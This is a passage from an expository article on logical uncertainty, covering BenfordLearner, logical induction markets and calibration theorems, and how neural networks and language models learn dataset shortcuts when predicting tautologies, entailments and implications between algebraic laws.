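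Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the algorithm's probabilities tend to p on every irreducible pattern S with probability p. Let Z be the program that recognises S. If P is close to p, X = Z answers every objection Y, because Y then selects a part of S in which the frequency of true sentences is close to p. The score for this P therefore stays below some constant C, however large N is.

Now suppose P differs from p by at least ε, and let Z be the objection. A score below C requires a program X of fewer than C bits, and only finitely many exist. Each one that still accepts sentences far along S selects an infinite part of S, whose frequency tends to p. The second number in the score then grows roughly like ε√Q and eventually exceeds C. So only values of P near p can be chosen.

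Stopping at the first unsettled sentence prevents a bias that *Benford Test with Gaps* describes. If the true sentences in a class have short proofs but the false ones have only long refutations, almost all the settled sentences will be true, whatever the real frequency is.

The running time is of order T(N) · N⁴ · log T(N), because there are about N choices each for P, X, Y and the sentence to check. For the millionth sentence, that is up to 10²⁴ combinations, and each can take T(N) steps. The Benford sentences, which gave the test its name, also provide very little data. The algorithm would settle the sentences about 27 and 7,625,597,484,987, both of which are false, and then stop at 3↑³3. The theorem proves that this kind of learning is possible in principle, but no computer will ever demonstrate it on the Benford sentences.

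The algorithm's probabilities are not guaranteed to obey the laws of probability in the limit, which is the main drawback given in the 2016 version. However, if ψ is provable, the probabilities of ψ, ¬¬ψ, ¬¬¬¬ψ and so on tend to 1. If ψ is undecidable, it is unclear whether they converge.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes an algorithm that learns frequencies and also obeys the laws of probability in the limit. In the paper's imagined market, traders buy and sell shares in sentences. A share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. Its price on day n, Pₙ(φ), is between 0 and 1 and serves as the probability of φ. Meanwhile, a deductive process lists more and more theorems. For example, by day n it might have listed every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

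A trader is a program that, in time polynomial in n, produces a rule for buying and selling shares on day n. The rule can depend on all prices through day n, but only continuously, so a tiny change in price cannot cause a jump in the number of shares traded. Otherwise there might be no workable price for a sentence like "this sentence's price is below 50 cents". A trader that bought it below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or more would profit at every price. A continuous rule that changes from buying to selling passes through a price at which the trader does neither.

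Before all the sentences are settled, a trader's holdings have a value under each assignment of truth values that respects the connectives and makes all theorems listed so far true. A trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and all such assignments, are bounded below but not above, meaning that it risks a limited amount for possible gains that have no limit. A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

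For example, if "1 + 1 = 2" costs 50 cents forever, a trader can buy one share a day and gain 50 cents on each share once the sentence is listed as a theorem. Traders can also profit from sentences that will never be settled. Suppose φ ∨ ψ is a theorem but neither φ nor ψ is. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 in total but are worth at least $10 under every truth assignment not yet ruled out.

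One can compute such a market as follows:

1. List all polynomial-time traders and limit the losses of each to a fixed budget.
2. Combine them into one large trader, with weights that shrink fast enough to keep the total risk finite.
3. On each day n, search for prices at which the large trader's new trades gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars under any assignment. Such prices exist because the trading rules are continuous.

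The large trader can never gain more than $1 in total. If any trader on the list exploited the market, the large trader would too, so none of them does.

The price of each sentence converges, and the limits form a probability distribution over complete theories. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) also explains that the prices of undecidable sentences converge to values strictly between 0 and 1.

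### Calibration and unpredictable sequences

The results on frequencies concern a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … that a program can write down in polynomial time, each of which the theory either proves or disproves. They describe Pₙ(φₙ), the price of the nth sentence on day n, which may be long before the deductive process reaches that sentence.

The calibration theorem concerns the days on which this price is between a and b. (Days when the price is near a or b count only in part, to keep the rule continuous.) If the total count of these days is infinite and the share of true sentences among them converges, its limit is between a and b. If the share does not converge, it still has a limit point in that range, a number it comes arbitrarily close to infinitely often.

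The second case can occur even when the prices are sensible. Suppose the sequence consists of blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on sentences, and every sentence in a block is the same claim, that some very distant digit of π is even. A price of 50 cents is reasonable for each sentence. But each new block makes up about 90 per cent of the sequence so far, so the share of true sentences is at least about 90 per cent after a true block and at most about 10 per cent after a false one.

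Calibration is also a weak requirement. Someone who gave every long implication formula in one variable a 72.4 per cent chance of being a tautology would be well calibrated, but would ignore everything about the formulas except their length. A stronger theorem rules this out. Let w₁, w₂, … be weights between 0 and 1 that have an infinite sum and follow a continuous, polynomial-time rule based on the prices. Then the weighted average of price minus truth value (1 for true, 0 for false) has 0 as a limit point, so if it converges, it converges to 0. If each weight is 0 or 1, the weights select a subsequence, and the average is taken over that subsequence.

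With good feedback, it always converges to 0. Good feedback requires the weights to be zero except on certain days f(1) < f(2) < …, where f(n) > n, f(n) can be computed in time polynomial in f(n), and the truth value of φ at f(n) can be computed in time at most proportional to f(n + 1). Roughly, the outcome of each selected sentence must be available before the next one comes up.

Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence of sentences pseudorandom with frequency p if the weighted share of true sentences tends to p for every choice of weights allowed in the theorem on bias. They prove that Pₙ(φₙ) tends to p for such a sequence. For example, let φₙ state that a certain digit of π is a 7, where the digit's position grows extremely fast with n. Then Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1/10 if no efficient method can predict these digits, which is an assumption, as it is for the Benford sentences.

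The proof shows that a trader could profit from any persistent error. Suppose the price is below p − ε infinitely often. A trader can buy on those days, never holding more than one unsettled share. In the long run a fraction p of its purchases pays $1, so it gains on average at least about ε per share, and the limit on unsettled shares keeps its risk bounded. If the price is above p + ε infinitely often, the trader sells instead.

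The blocks are not pseudorandom in this sense, because their frequency of truth does not converge. A more general version of the theorem covers them because its definition of pseudorandomness uses fewer weightings. For some function f of the kind used for feedback, the weights between day n and day f(n) must sum to less than a constant, which leaves time to settle most earlier sentences before much new weight accumulates. If the digits of π are unpredictable in this weaker sense, the price of the sentences in the blocks tends to 50 cents.

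### How long convergence takes

None of these theorems guarantees anything about a particular day, because a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if all its prices on the first million days are replaced with zeros.

There is also no general way to calculate how long one has to wait. Suppose a computable function gave, for each theorem φ and each ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε. We could then decide whether any given sentence φ is provable by running two searches in parallel, one for a proof of φ and the other for an ε and a day after the corresponding deadline on which the price of φ is 1 − ε or less. If φ is provable, only the first search succeeds. If φ is not provable, the limit of its price is below 1, so the second succeeds. But no algorithm can decide provability in a consistent theory that can describe all computations.

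Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Ten years later, *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents it as one answer to logical uncertainty. Its example is a program that has not yet found a proof either way but must predict whether another program will cooperate.

### Which class a sentence belongs to

The density of 0.724 is the right probability that an implication formula in one variable is a tautology if one knows only that the formula is long. The estimate changes if one also knows that one side of the main arrow is just p. If the left side is p, the formula is a tautology whatever is on the right. If the right side is p, the formula is a tautology exactly when the left side is not, which has a limiting probability of 0.276.

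| Class of long formulas | Share of all formulas | Share of tautologies in the class |
|---|---|---|
| all | 1 | 0.724 |
| p → B | 1/4 | 1 |
| A → p | 1/4 | 0.276 |
| neither side is just p | 1/2 | 0.809 |

These figures follow from the same recurrences as the density. Each is correct for a formula drawn at random from its class. But anyone who can see the formula knows which of the three smaller classes it is in, and 0.724 is wrong for all three. The classes can be divided further until nothing is left to estimate, since a single pass to compute the formula's value when p is false shows whether it is a tautology. If a program lists such formulas in polynomial time, a logical inductor's price for "the nth formula is a tautology" on day n therefore approaches the true answer, regardless of the density.

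Sentences with quantifiers are harder to settle, but the overall density of true ones is no better as an estimate of a given sentence's probability. A program can quickly recognise sentences padded with a fixed valid sentence τ, such as ψ ∨ τ (always true) and ψ ∧ ¬τ (always false), so the set of all sentences is not an irreducible pattern for any p. Whatever the density is, both algorithms learn to give sentences of the form ψ ∨ τ a probability near 1 and sentences of the form ψ ∧ ¬τ a probability near 0.

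Finer classes also matter when sentences are too hard to check directly. The original Benford test, in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty The Benford Test*, used the numbers n↑ⁿn instead of 3↑ⁿ3. If n is a power of 10, so is n↑ⁿn, and its first digit is 1. Powers of 10 are so rare that they don't affect the overall frequency, which is presumably still 0.301. The sentence for n = 1,000 therefore belongs to one class with a frequency of 0.301 and another with a frequency of 1, and the right probability is 1. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty Irreducible Patterns* switched to 3↑ⁿ3 to remove these exceptions, but BenfordLearner also passes the original test.

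BenfordLearner handles the exceptions through its objections. Let X be the class of all n, let P be 0.301, and let Y be the class of powers of 10. Every sentence in the overlap is true, so |F − P| is 0.699 and the score grows as more of these sentences are settled. Eventually the score exceeds the length of a program that recognises the powers of 10, and P = 1 does better than P = 0.301. If both programs were 100 bits long, the score would reach 100 only after about 600 million sentences in the overlap had been settled.

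In a logical inductor, a trader forces the correction by buying only when n is a power of 10 and the price is clearly below $1. The market has to raise the price on those days to avoid exploitation. On the other days, the price still tends to 0.301 if those sentences are pseudorandom.

Two irreducible patterns with different probabilities cannot have infinitely many sentences in common. If they did, a fast program could recognise the common part, and the frequency of true sentences in it would have to tend to both probabilities. But a single sentence, such as "the first digit of 3↑³3 is 1", can be put at the start of a sequence with any frequency of true sentences from 0 to 1, and the theorems do not determine which sequence to use because they concern only limits. BenfordLearner's estimate for that sentence depends on which classes have short descriptions in the chosen programming language.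 The market's price depends on the order in which one lists the traders, among other details.

An earlier method failed because it did not treat the classes separately. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes it as a variant of Solomonoff induction, which predicts a sequence by favouring short programs that fit the data so far. The method samples random programs until one has answered every settled question correctly, then uses that program's answer to the next question. If A and B are unrelated Benford sentences and B comes much later in the list, the sentence "A if and only if B" should get a probability of 0.301² + 0.699², or about 0.579, and the sampled programs learn to guess "true" that often.

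By the time B comes up, the programs have had time to compute whether A is true. If A is true, a program that guessed "true" for "A if and only if B" can keep a perfect record only if B is also true, so it answers "true" for B. About 58 per cent of the sampled programs do this, although the right probability for B is still 0.301. If A is false, about 42 per cent answer "true" for B. The discussion under the post gives this argument, without a full proof, for a list containing only sentences like B and "A if and only if B". BenfordLearner does not have this problem, because it never requires one program to be right about everything.

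Undecidable sentences are harder to accommodate, and they make up a positive share of all sentences in Bendkowski's notation for set theory. Suppose a third of the sentences in a sequence are provable, a third refutable and a third undecidable, with no detectable pattern. One might want the probabilities to tend to 1/2, the share of provable sentences among those that can be settled. *Benford Test with Gaps* argues that no algorithm M can meet this demand in general. Replace the nth sentence, if it is undecidable, with "either this sentence is true, or M gives a probability below 3/5 at least n times". (The argument assumes that the new sentence is still undecidable if the second part is false.)

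- If M gives probabilities below 3/5 only finitely often, only finitely many of the new sentences become provable. The proportions are still a third each, so M's probabilities should tend to 1/2, which is below 3/5.
- If M gives such probabilities infinitely often, all the new sentences are provable. Two thirds of the sequence is then provable and the rest refutable, so M's probabilities should tend to 2/3, but they keep falling below 3/5.

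The post proposes requiring only that the probabilities approach the range between the share of sentences that are provable and the share that are not refutable. In the original example, that range is 1/3 to 2/3. The post gives no algorithm that meets even this weaker requirement.

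## What trained predictors learn from random formulas

Unlike BenfordLearner and logical induction, a neural network trained on formulas labelled "true" or "false" comes with no proof that its estimates are right in the limit. The usual evidence that it works is a high score on formulas it has not seen, and the strength of that evidence depends on where the formulas came from.

### A high score without any hard cases

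Lescanne's sample of 20,000 random implication formulas contained 759 tautologies, so a predictor that always answers "no" is right 96.2 per cent of the time. Lescanne's syntactic test, which mostly checks whether the goal is among the premises, identifies 733 of the tautologies and accepts no non-tautologies. It therefore classifies 99.87 per cent of the sample correctly, even though it misses all 26 tautologies that require more than this test.

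| Measure | Always "no" | Syntactic test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.2% | 99.87% |
| Recall (share of tautologies found) | 0 | 96.6% |
| Accuracy on a balanced test set | 50% | 98.3% |
| Log loss | 0.161 | 0.010 |
| Recall on the 26 remaining tautologies | 0 | 0 |

A balanced test set contains equally many tautologies and non-tautologies. Log loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the predictor gave to the correct answer, so lower is better. For this row, "always no" is changed to give every formula a 3.8 per cent probability of being a tautology. The syntactic test is changed to give 100 per cent to formulas that pass and 0.13 per cent to the rest. Giving every formula a probability of 0 would make the log loss infinite, because 759 of the formulas are tautologies.

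A predictor that always answers "not a tautology" has high accuracy, but its recall is zero and it does no better than chance on a balanced test set. The syntactic test does well on all the usual measures, and even removes 94 per cent of the log loss. Showing its limits requires discarding every formula that passes the test and balancing the rest. Only 26 tautologies in Lescanne's sample are usable for this, and collecting a thousand would take about 770,000 random formulas.

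Longer formulas don't prevent a predictor from scoring well with a shortcut. As formulas get longer in this model, tautologies become rarer and almost all of them are simple, meaning that the goal is among the premises. Always answering "no" therefore approaches perfect accuracy, and checking whether the goal is among the premises approaches both perfect accuracy and perfect recall.

### Removing the giveaways

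Evans, Saxton and colleagues faced this problem when they built a data set for neural networks in *Can Neural Networks Understand Logical Entailment?* (2018). The task was to decide whether a propositional formula A entails a formula B, meaning that B is true under every assignment that makes A true. They found that balancing the two answers was not enough. Among randomly drawn pairs, A had "and" as its main connective in 35 per cent of the entailments but only 20 per cent of the other pairs. B had "or" as its main connective in 34 per cent of the entailments and 16 per cent of the other pairs. These differences arise because an "and" formula tends to be true under few assignments, which leaves few chances for a counterexample, and an "or" formula tends to be true under many.

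They therefore drew formulas in sets of four, where A₁ entails B₁ and A₂ entails B₂, but A₁ does not entail B₂ and A₂ does not entail B₁. Each formula then appears in one entailment and one non-entailment, so no property of A alone or B alone can help a predictor. This also excludes every B that is a tautology, such as the padded formula ψ ∨ τ, because every A would entail it. One weak clue remained, since B had an average of 1.25 variables missing from A when the entailment held and 1.60 when it did not.

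The networks trained on 100,000 pairs of formulas with up to ten connectives each. The table gives their accuracy as a percentage, and guessing would score 50%.

| Network | Similar formulas | 15–20 connectives | 20–26 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| sees which symbols occur, but not their order | 57.1 | 51.0 | 49.9 |
| Transformer | 56.8 | 50.8 | 50.3 |
| LSTM, reads from left to right | 68.3 | 58.1 | 52.7 |
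| TreeLSTM, follows the formula's structure | 77.8 | 74.2 | 59.3 |
| PossibleWorldNet | 98.6 | 96.7 | 73.4 |

Once most of the giveaways were removed, a small Transformer from 2018 did no better than a network that ignored word order. This is weak evidence about the Transformers behind today's language models. PossibleWorldNet, which Evans and colleagues designed for the task, evaluates both formulas in up to 256 random "worlds" and combines the results. This resembles checking 256 rows of a truth table. For formulas with 15 to 20 connectives, checking that many rows would find a counterexample, if there is one, about 97 per cent of the time. PossibleWorldNet, the best predictor, thus seems to have learned an approximate calculation rather than a statistical profile of entailments. The pairs in the last column are harder for it because their truth tables average about 850,000 rows.

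### Counting the rules

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, studied a simpler logic. Each problem lists facts, such as "Alice is smart", and rules, such as "if smart and cautious, then sad". The task is to decide whether a query, such as "Alice is sad", follows. The researchers first showed that BERT, a widely used language model at the time, was large enough for the task by setting its parameters by hand so that it solved every problem that needed up to ten steps. They then trained BERT to do the task.

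They could not draw the problems uniformly, because more than 99.99 per cent of all possible problems have the maximum of 30 predicates and 120 rules, just as most formulas are among the largest. So they first drew the numbers of predicates and rules, then filled in the rest by one of two methods. In "rule-priority", they drew facts and rules at random and worked out which predicates followed from them. In "label-priority", they chose at random which predicates were true, then drew facts and rules that agreed with that choice. Either method can produce any possible problem.

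| Trained on | Tested on | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rule-priority | rule-priority | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| rule-priority | label-priority | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| label-priority | label-priority | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| label-priority | rule-priority | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

After training on a mixture of both, BERT scored 95.6 per cent on six-step problems from the mixture, but 55.2 per cent on a variant of label-priority with more alternative proofs. The correct way to solve a problem is the same in every case, so BERT must have learned something else.

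The predictor learned to rely partly on the number of rules. Adding a rule can never make a provable query unprovable, so the query tends to be provable more often in problems with more rules. When problems are drawn by the rule-priority method, the query is provable in half of those with 38 rules and in 92.7 per cent of those with 80. This correlation exists for any natural method of drawing problems, but its exact shape differs between methods, so a predictor that relies on it does worse when the method changes.

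Zhang and colleagues removed this feature by discarding problems until, for each number of rules up to 80, provable and unprovable queries were about equally common. They had to generate ten times as many problems to get a training set of the same size. Accuracy on six-step label-priority problems rose from 57.3 to 68.1 per cent, which confirms that the feature had done harm but was not the only one. The number of facts and the average number of conditions per rule also help predict whether a query is provable.

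Combinations of features predict provability more strongly than single features do. The query is provable in 90.8 per cent of rule-priority problems with 15 facts. The figure rises to 97.5 per cent if the rules also have a certain average length, and to 99.1 per cent if there are also exactly 58 rules. Only nine in a thousand of these last problems are unprovable, so balancing them with provable ones would mean discarding 982 of every thousand. Zhang and colleagues concluded that removing all such features together is computationally infeasible.

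In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) edit problems instead of discarding them, which is more efficient. To make an unprovable query provable, they add one rule that completes a proof and delete another with the same conclusion. This changes the answer while keeping the counts nearly the same. Adding the edited problems reduced the answer's correlation with the number of rules from 0.28 to 0.02, and its correlation with the number of times the query occurs from 0.43 to 0.08.

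Networks trained on rule-priority problems of up to six steps were tested on label-priority problems. They learned both to answer directly and to write out a derivation first. As the number of layers increased from 8 to 128, the direct answers became about as accurate as those that followed a derivation. On problems longer than six steps, writing out the derivation still worked better. BERT's failure to transfer was therefore avoidable, at least in this small logic and with a network that receives each symbol's role (fact, condition or conclusion) as part of its input.

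The edited problems raised direct accuracy by about seven points when the network also trained on derivations, but made no measurable difference when it trained only on answers. Vompa and Tammet suggest that a network that relies on shortcuts has nothing to learn from once they are removed.

### Guessing implications between algebraic laws

The equational theories problems are closer to real mathematics. They concern whether one law implies another in every magma, which is a set with one binary operation ∗ that need not obey any rules. For example, x = x ∗ y implies x = x ∗ x, because y can be x. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) settled all 22,033,636 ordered pairs of the 4,694 shortest laws and found that 37.12 per cent of the implications are true. A predictor that always answers "false" is therefore right 62.9 per cent of the time.

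As with tautologies, many of the true implications are obvious from their form. In the law x = y ∗ z, the right side does not depend on x, so all elements must be equal, and a magma with one element satisfies every law. The same is true of any law that equates a single variable with an expression that does not contain it. The 4,694 laws use the operation at most four times, and 1 + 2 + 10 + 75 + 728 = 816 of them have this form. (The terms of this sum are also the numbers of implication formulas of sizes 1 to 5 up to renaming.) Each of the 816 implies all 4,694 laws, which accounts for 47 per cent of all true implications. Answering "true" when the first law is one of the 816 and "false" otherwise is 80.3 per cent accurate, without looking at the second law.

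In 2026, the SAIR Foundation launched a competition to write a short prompt that helps language models guess whether these implications are true. In *Less Is More*, Cázares (2026) tested more than 40 prompts, mainly on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Without help, the model recognised about 92 per cent of both the true and the false implications in an ordinary sample. On 400 harder problems, about half of them true, its accuracy was only 59.75 per cent. It recognised 82.6 per cent of the true implications but only 38.0 per cent of the false ones, so most of its errors were false implications that it labelled true.

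The best prompt raised accuracy on these problems to 79.25 per cent. In the organisers' own evaluation, however, the model scored 55.5 per cent with this prompt and 56.3 per cent with none. Other entries had the same difficulty with two sets of hard problems, even though both sets were about half true:

| Prompt | Second hard set | Third hard set |
|---|---|---|
| best on the second set | 99.0% | 56.3% |
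| best on the third set | 51.0% | 81.3% |
| decision tree on five syntactic features | 80.0% | 59.0% |
| best on both sets together | 83.0% | 70.8% |

The decision tree uses features such as the number of variables and the depth of nesting, and contains no algebra. It still got 80 per cent on one set, so much of a good score can come from form alone. Cázares relied on interim results, and some of the tests used as few as ten problems, so the individual percentages are uncertain. But a drop of 43 points is hard to explain by chance. The results also don't show a limit for language models in general, since the strongest of the 25 models in the organisers' benchmark got 90.2 per cent on hard problems without any prompt.

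### Estimating truth and finding a proof

In the competition's second stage, according to SAIR Foundation's *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, each "true" or "false" answer must come with a proof in the formal language Lean or a finite magma that satisfies the first law but not the second. Base rates and syntactic features can still suggest which to look for, but they cannot make a wrong answer pass. The correctness of a proof also does not depend on the distribution the problem came from.

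A finite search cannot settle every false implication, contrary to what Cázares states. *The Equational Theories Project* gives two laws, numbered 206 and 1648, that imply each other in every finite magma, although neither implies the other in infinite ones. A search through finite magmas for a counterexample to either implication would never end.

Systems that search for proofs often try to prove both a statement and its negation. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) describes a prover that tries to prove the negation of statements it could not solve, and *Formal Conjectures* (2026) collects open problems in a form that lets a system prove either the statement or its negation. The prover's instructions in *h1* (2026) include a warning that failing to prove a statement is no reason to call it false.

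The warning makes sense for a system that has to deliver proofs, but anyone estimating whether a statement is true should take a failed proof search into account. Suppose half the statements of some kind are true and a prover finds proofs for 90 per cent of the true ones. If it fails on a statement, the probability that the statement is true falls from 50 to about 9 per cent. Nobody knows the success rate for open conjectures, so a failed search is much harder to interpret there.

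It is also difficult to measure how well a model estimates the truth of open conjectures, because there is no answer key. One can, however, ask a model how likely it is to settle a conjecture and then let it try. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, did this with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. The model chose 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50 per cent chance of proving or disproving. After excluding 13, mostly because they were already solved or badly stated, the researchers compared its forecasts with the results:

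| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The forecasts implied about 54 successes, but there were nine. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, was 0.351. This was worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50 per cent for every conjecture, or the 0.093 from forecasting the actual success rate of 10.3 per cent. But a constant forecast cannot rank the conjectures, and the model gave a randomly chosen success a higher chance than a randomly chosen failure 71 per cent of the time, so its forecasts were useful for deciding what to try first.

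With only nine successes, the 71 per cent is a rough figure. It also does not measure how well a model judges what is true, because a model may assign a conjecture a probability near 1 and still be unable to prove it, and a counterexample counted as a success just as a proof did. Calibration may improve as models do. In tests on proofs from equational axioms, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that stronger models' stated confidence in their answers tended to be better calibrated.

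### Conjectures that people choose

One can object that random formulas are the wrong test because mathematicians don't choose their conjectures at random. They usually propose a statement because it holds in many cases they have checked, resembles a known theorem or would explain something. The subject and form of a conjecture may therefore carry information about whether it is true, and a predictor that picks this up has learned something about mathematics.

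This objection is largely right about how useful a feature is as evidence. Even the number of rules is good evidence for someone who knows nothing else about a problem. BERT went wrong by relying on it when the problem contained enough information to work out the answer. Nobody can yet do the calculation that would make such evidence redundant for an open conjecture, so a reasoner has to use whatever class of similar statements seems most informative.

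There is less evidence that trained predictors benefit from such regularities. Evans and colleagues also tested their networks on 100 examples based on logic textbooks. A network that follows the formula's structure scored 85 per cent on these, compared with 72 per cent on random formulas like those in its training data. But the textbook formulas were shorter, and the researchers had made the false examples by altering true ones. In Khaitan and colleagues' study, the 17 conjectures with a stated chance of at least 75 per cent had a success rate of 23.5 per cent, compared with 7.1 per cent for the rest. This is a useful regularity in problems posed by people, although it concerns how tractable they are.

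*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that language models of the time solved well-known puzzles but tended to fail on versions altered to make them trivial, in ways that suggested they had memorised the originals.

A predictor can learn only from settled conjectures, which are not a random sample because the easy ones tend to be settled first. BenfordLearner avoids this bias by stopping at the first unsettled sentence, but a network trained on the mathematical literature has no such safeguard. The equational theories are unusual because the project settled every pair.

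Regularities in human conjectures also last only as long as people keep choosing conjectures in the same way. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) points out that statistical training guarantees good results only on average and only close to the training distribution. A program that generates millions of conjectures would produce a different distribution, in which resemblance to a famous theorem might not help predict whether a statement is true.
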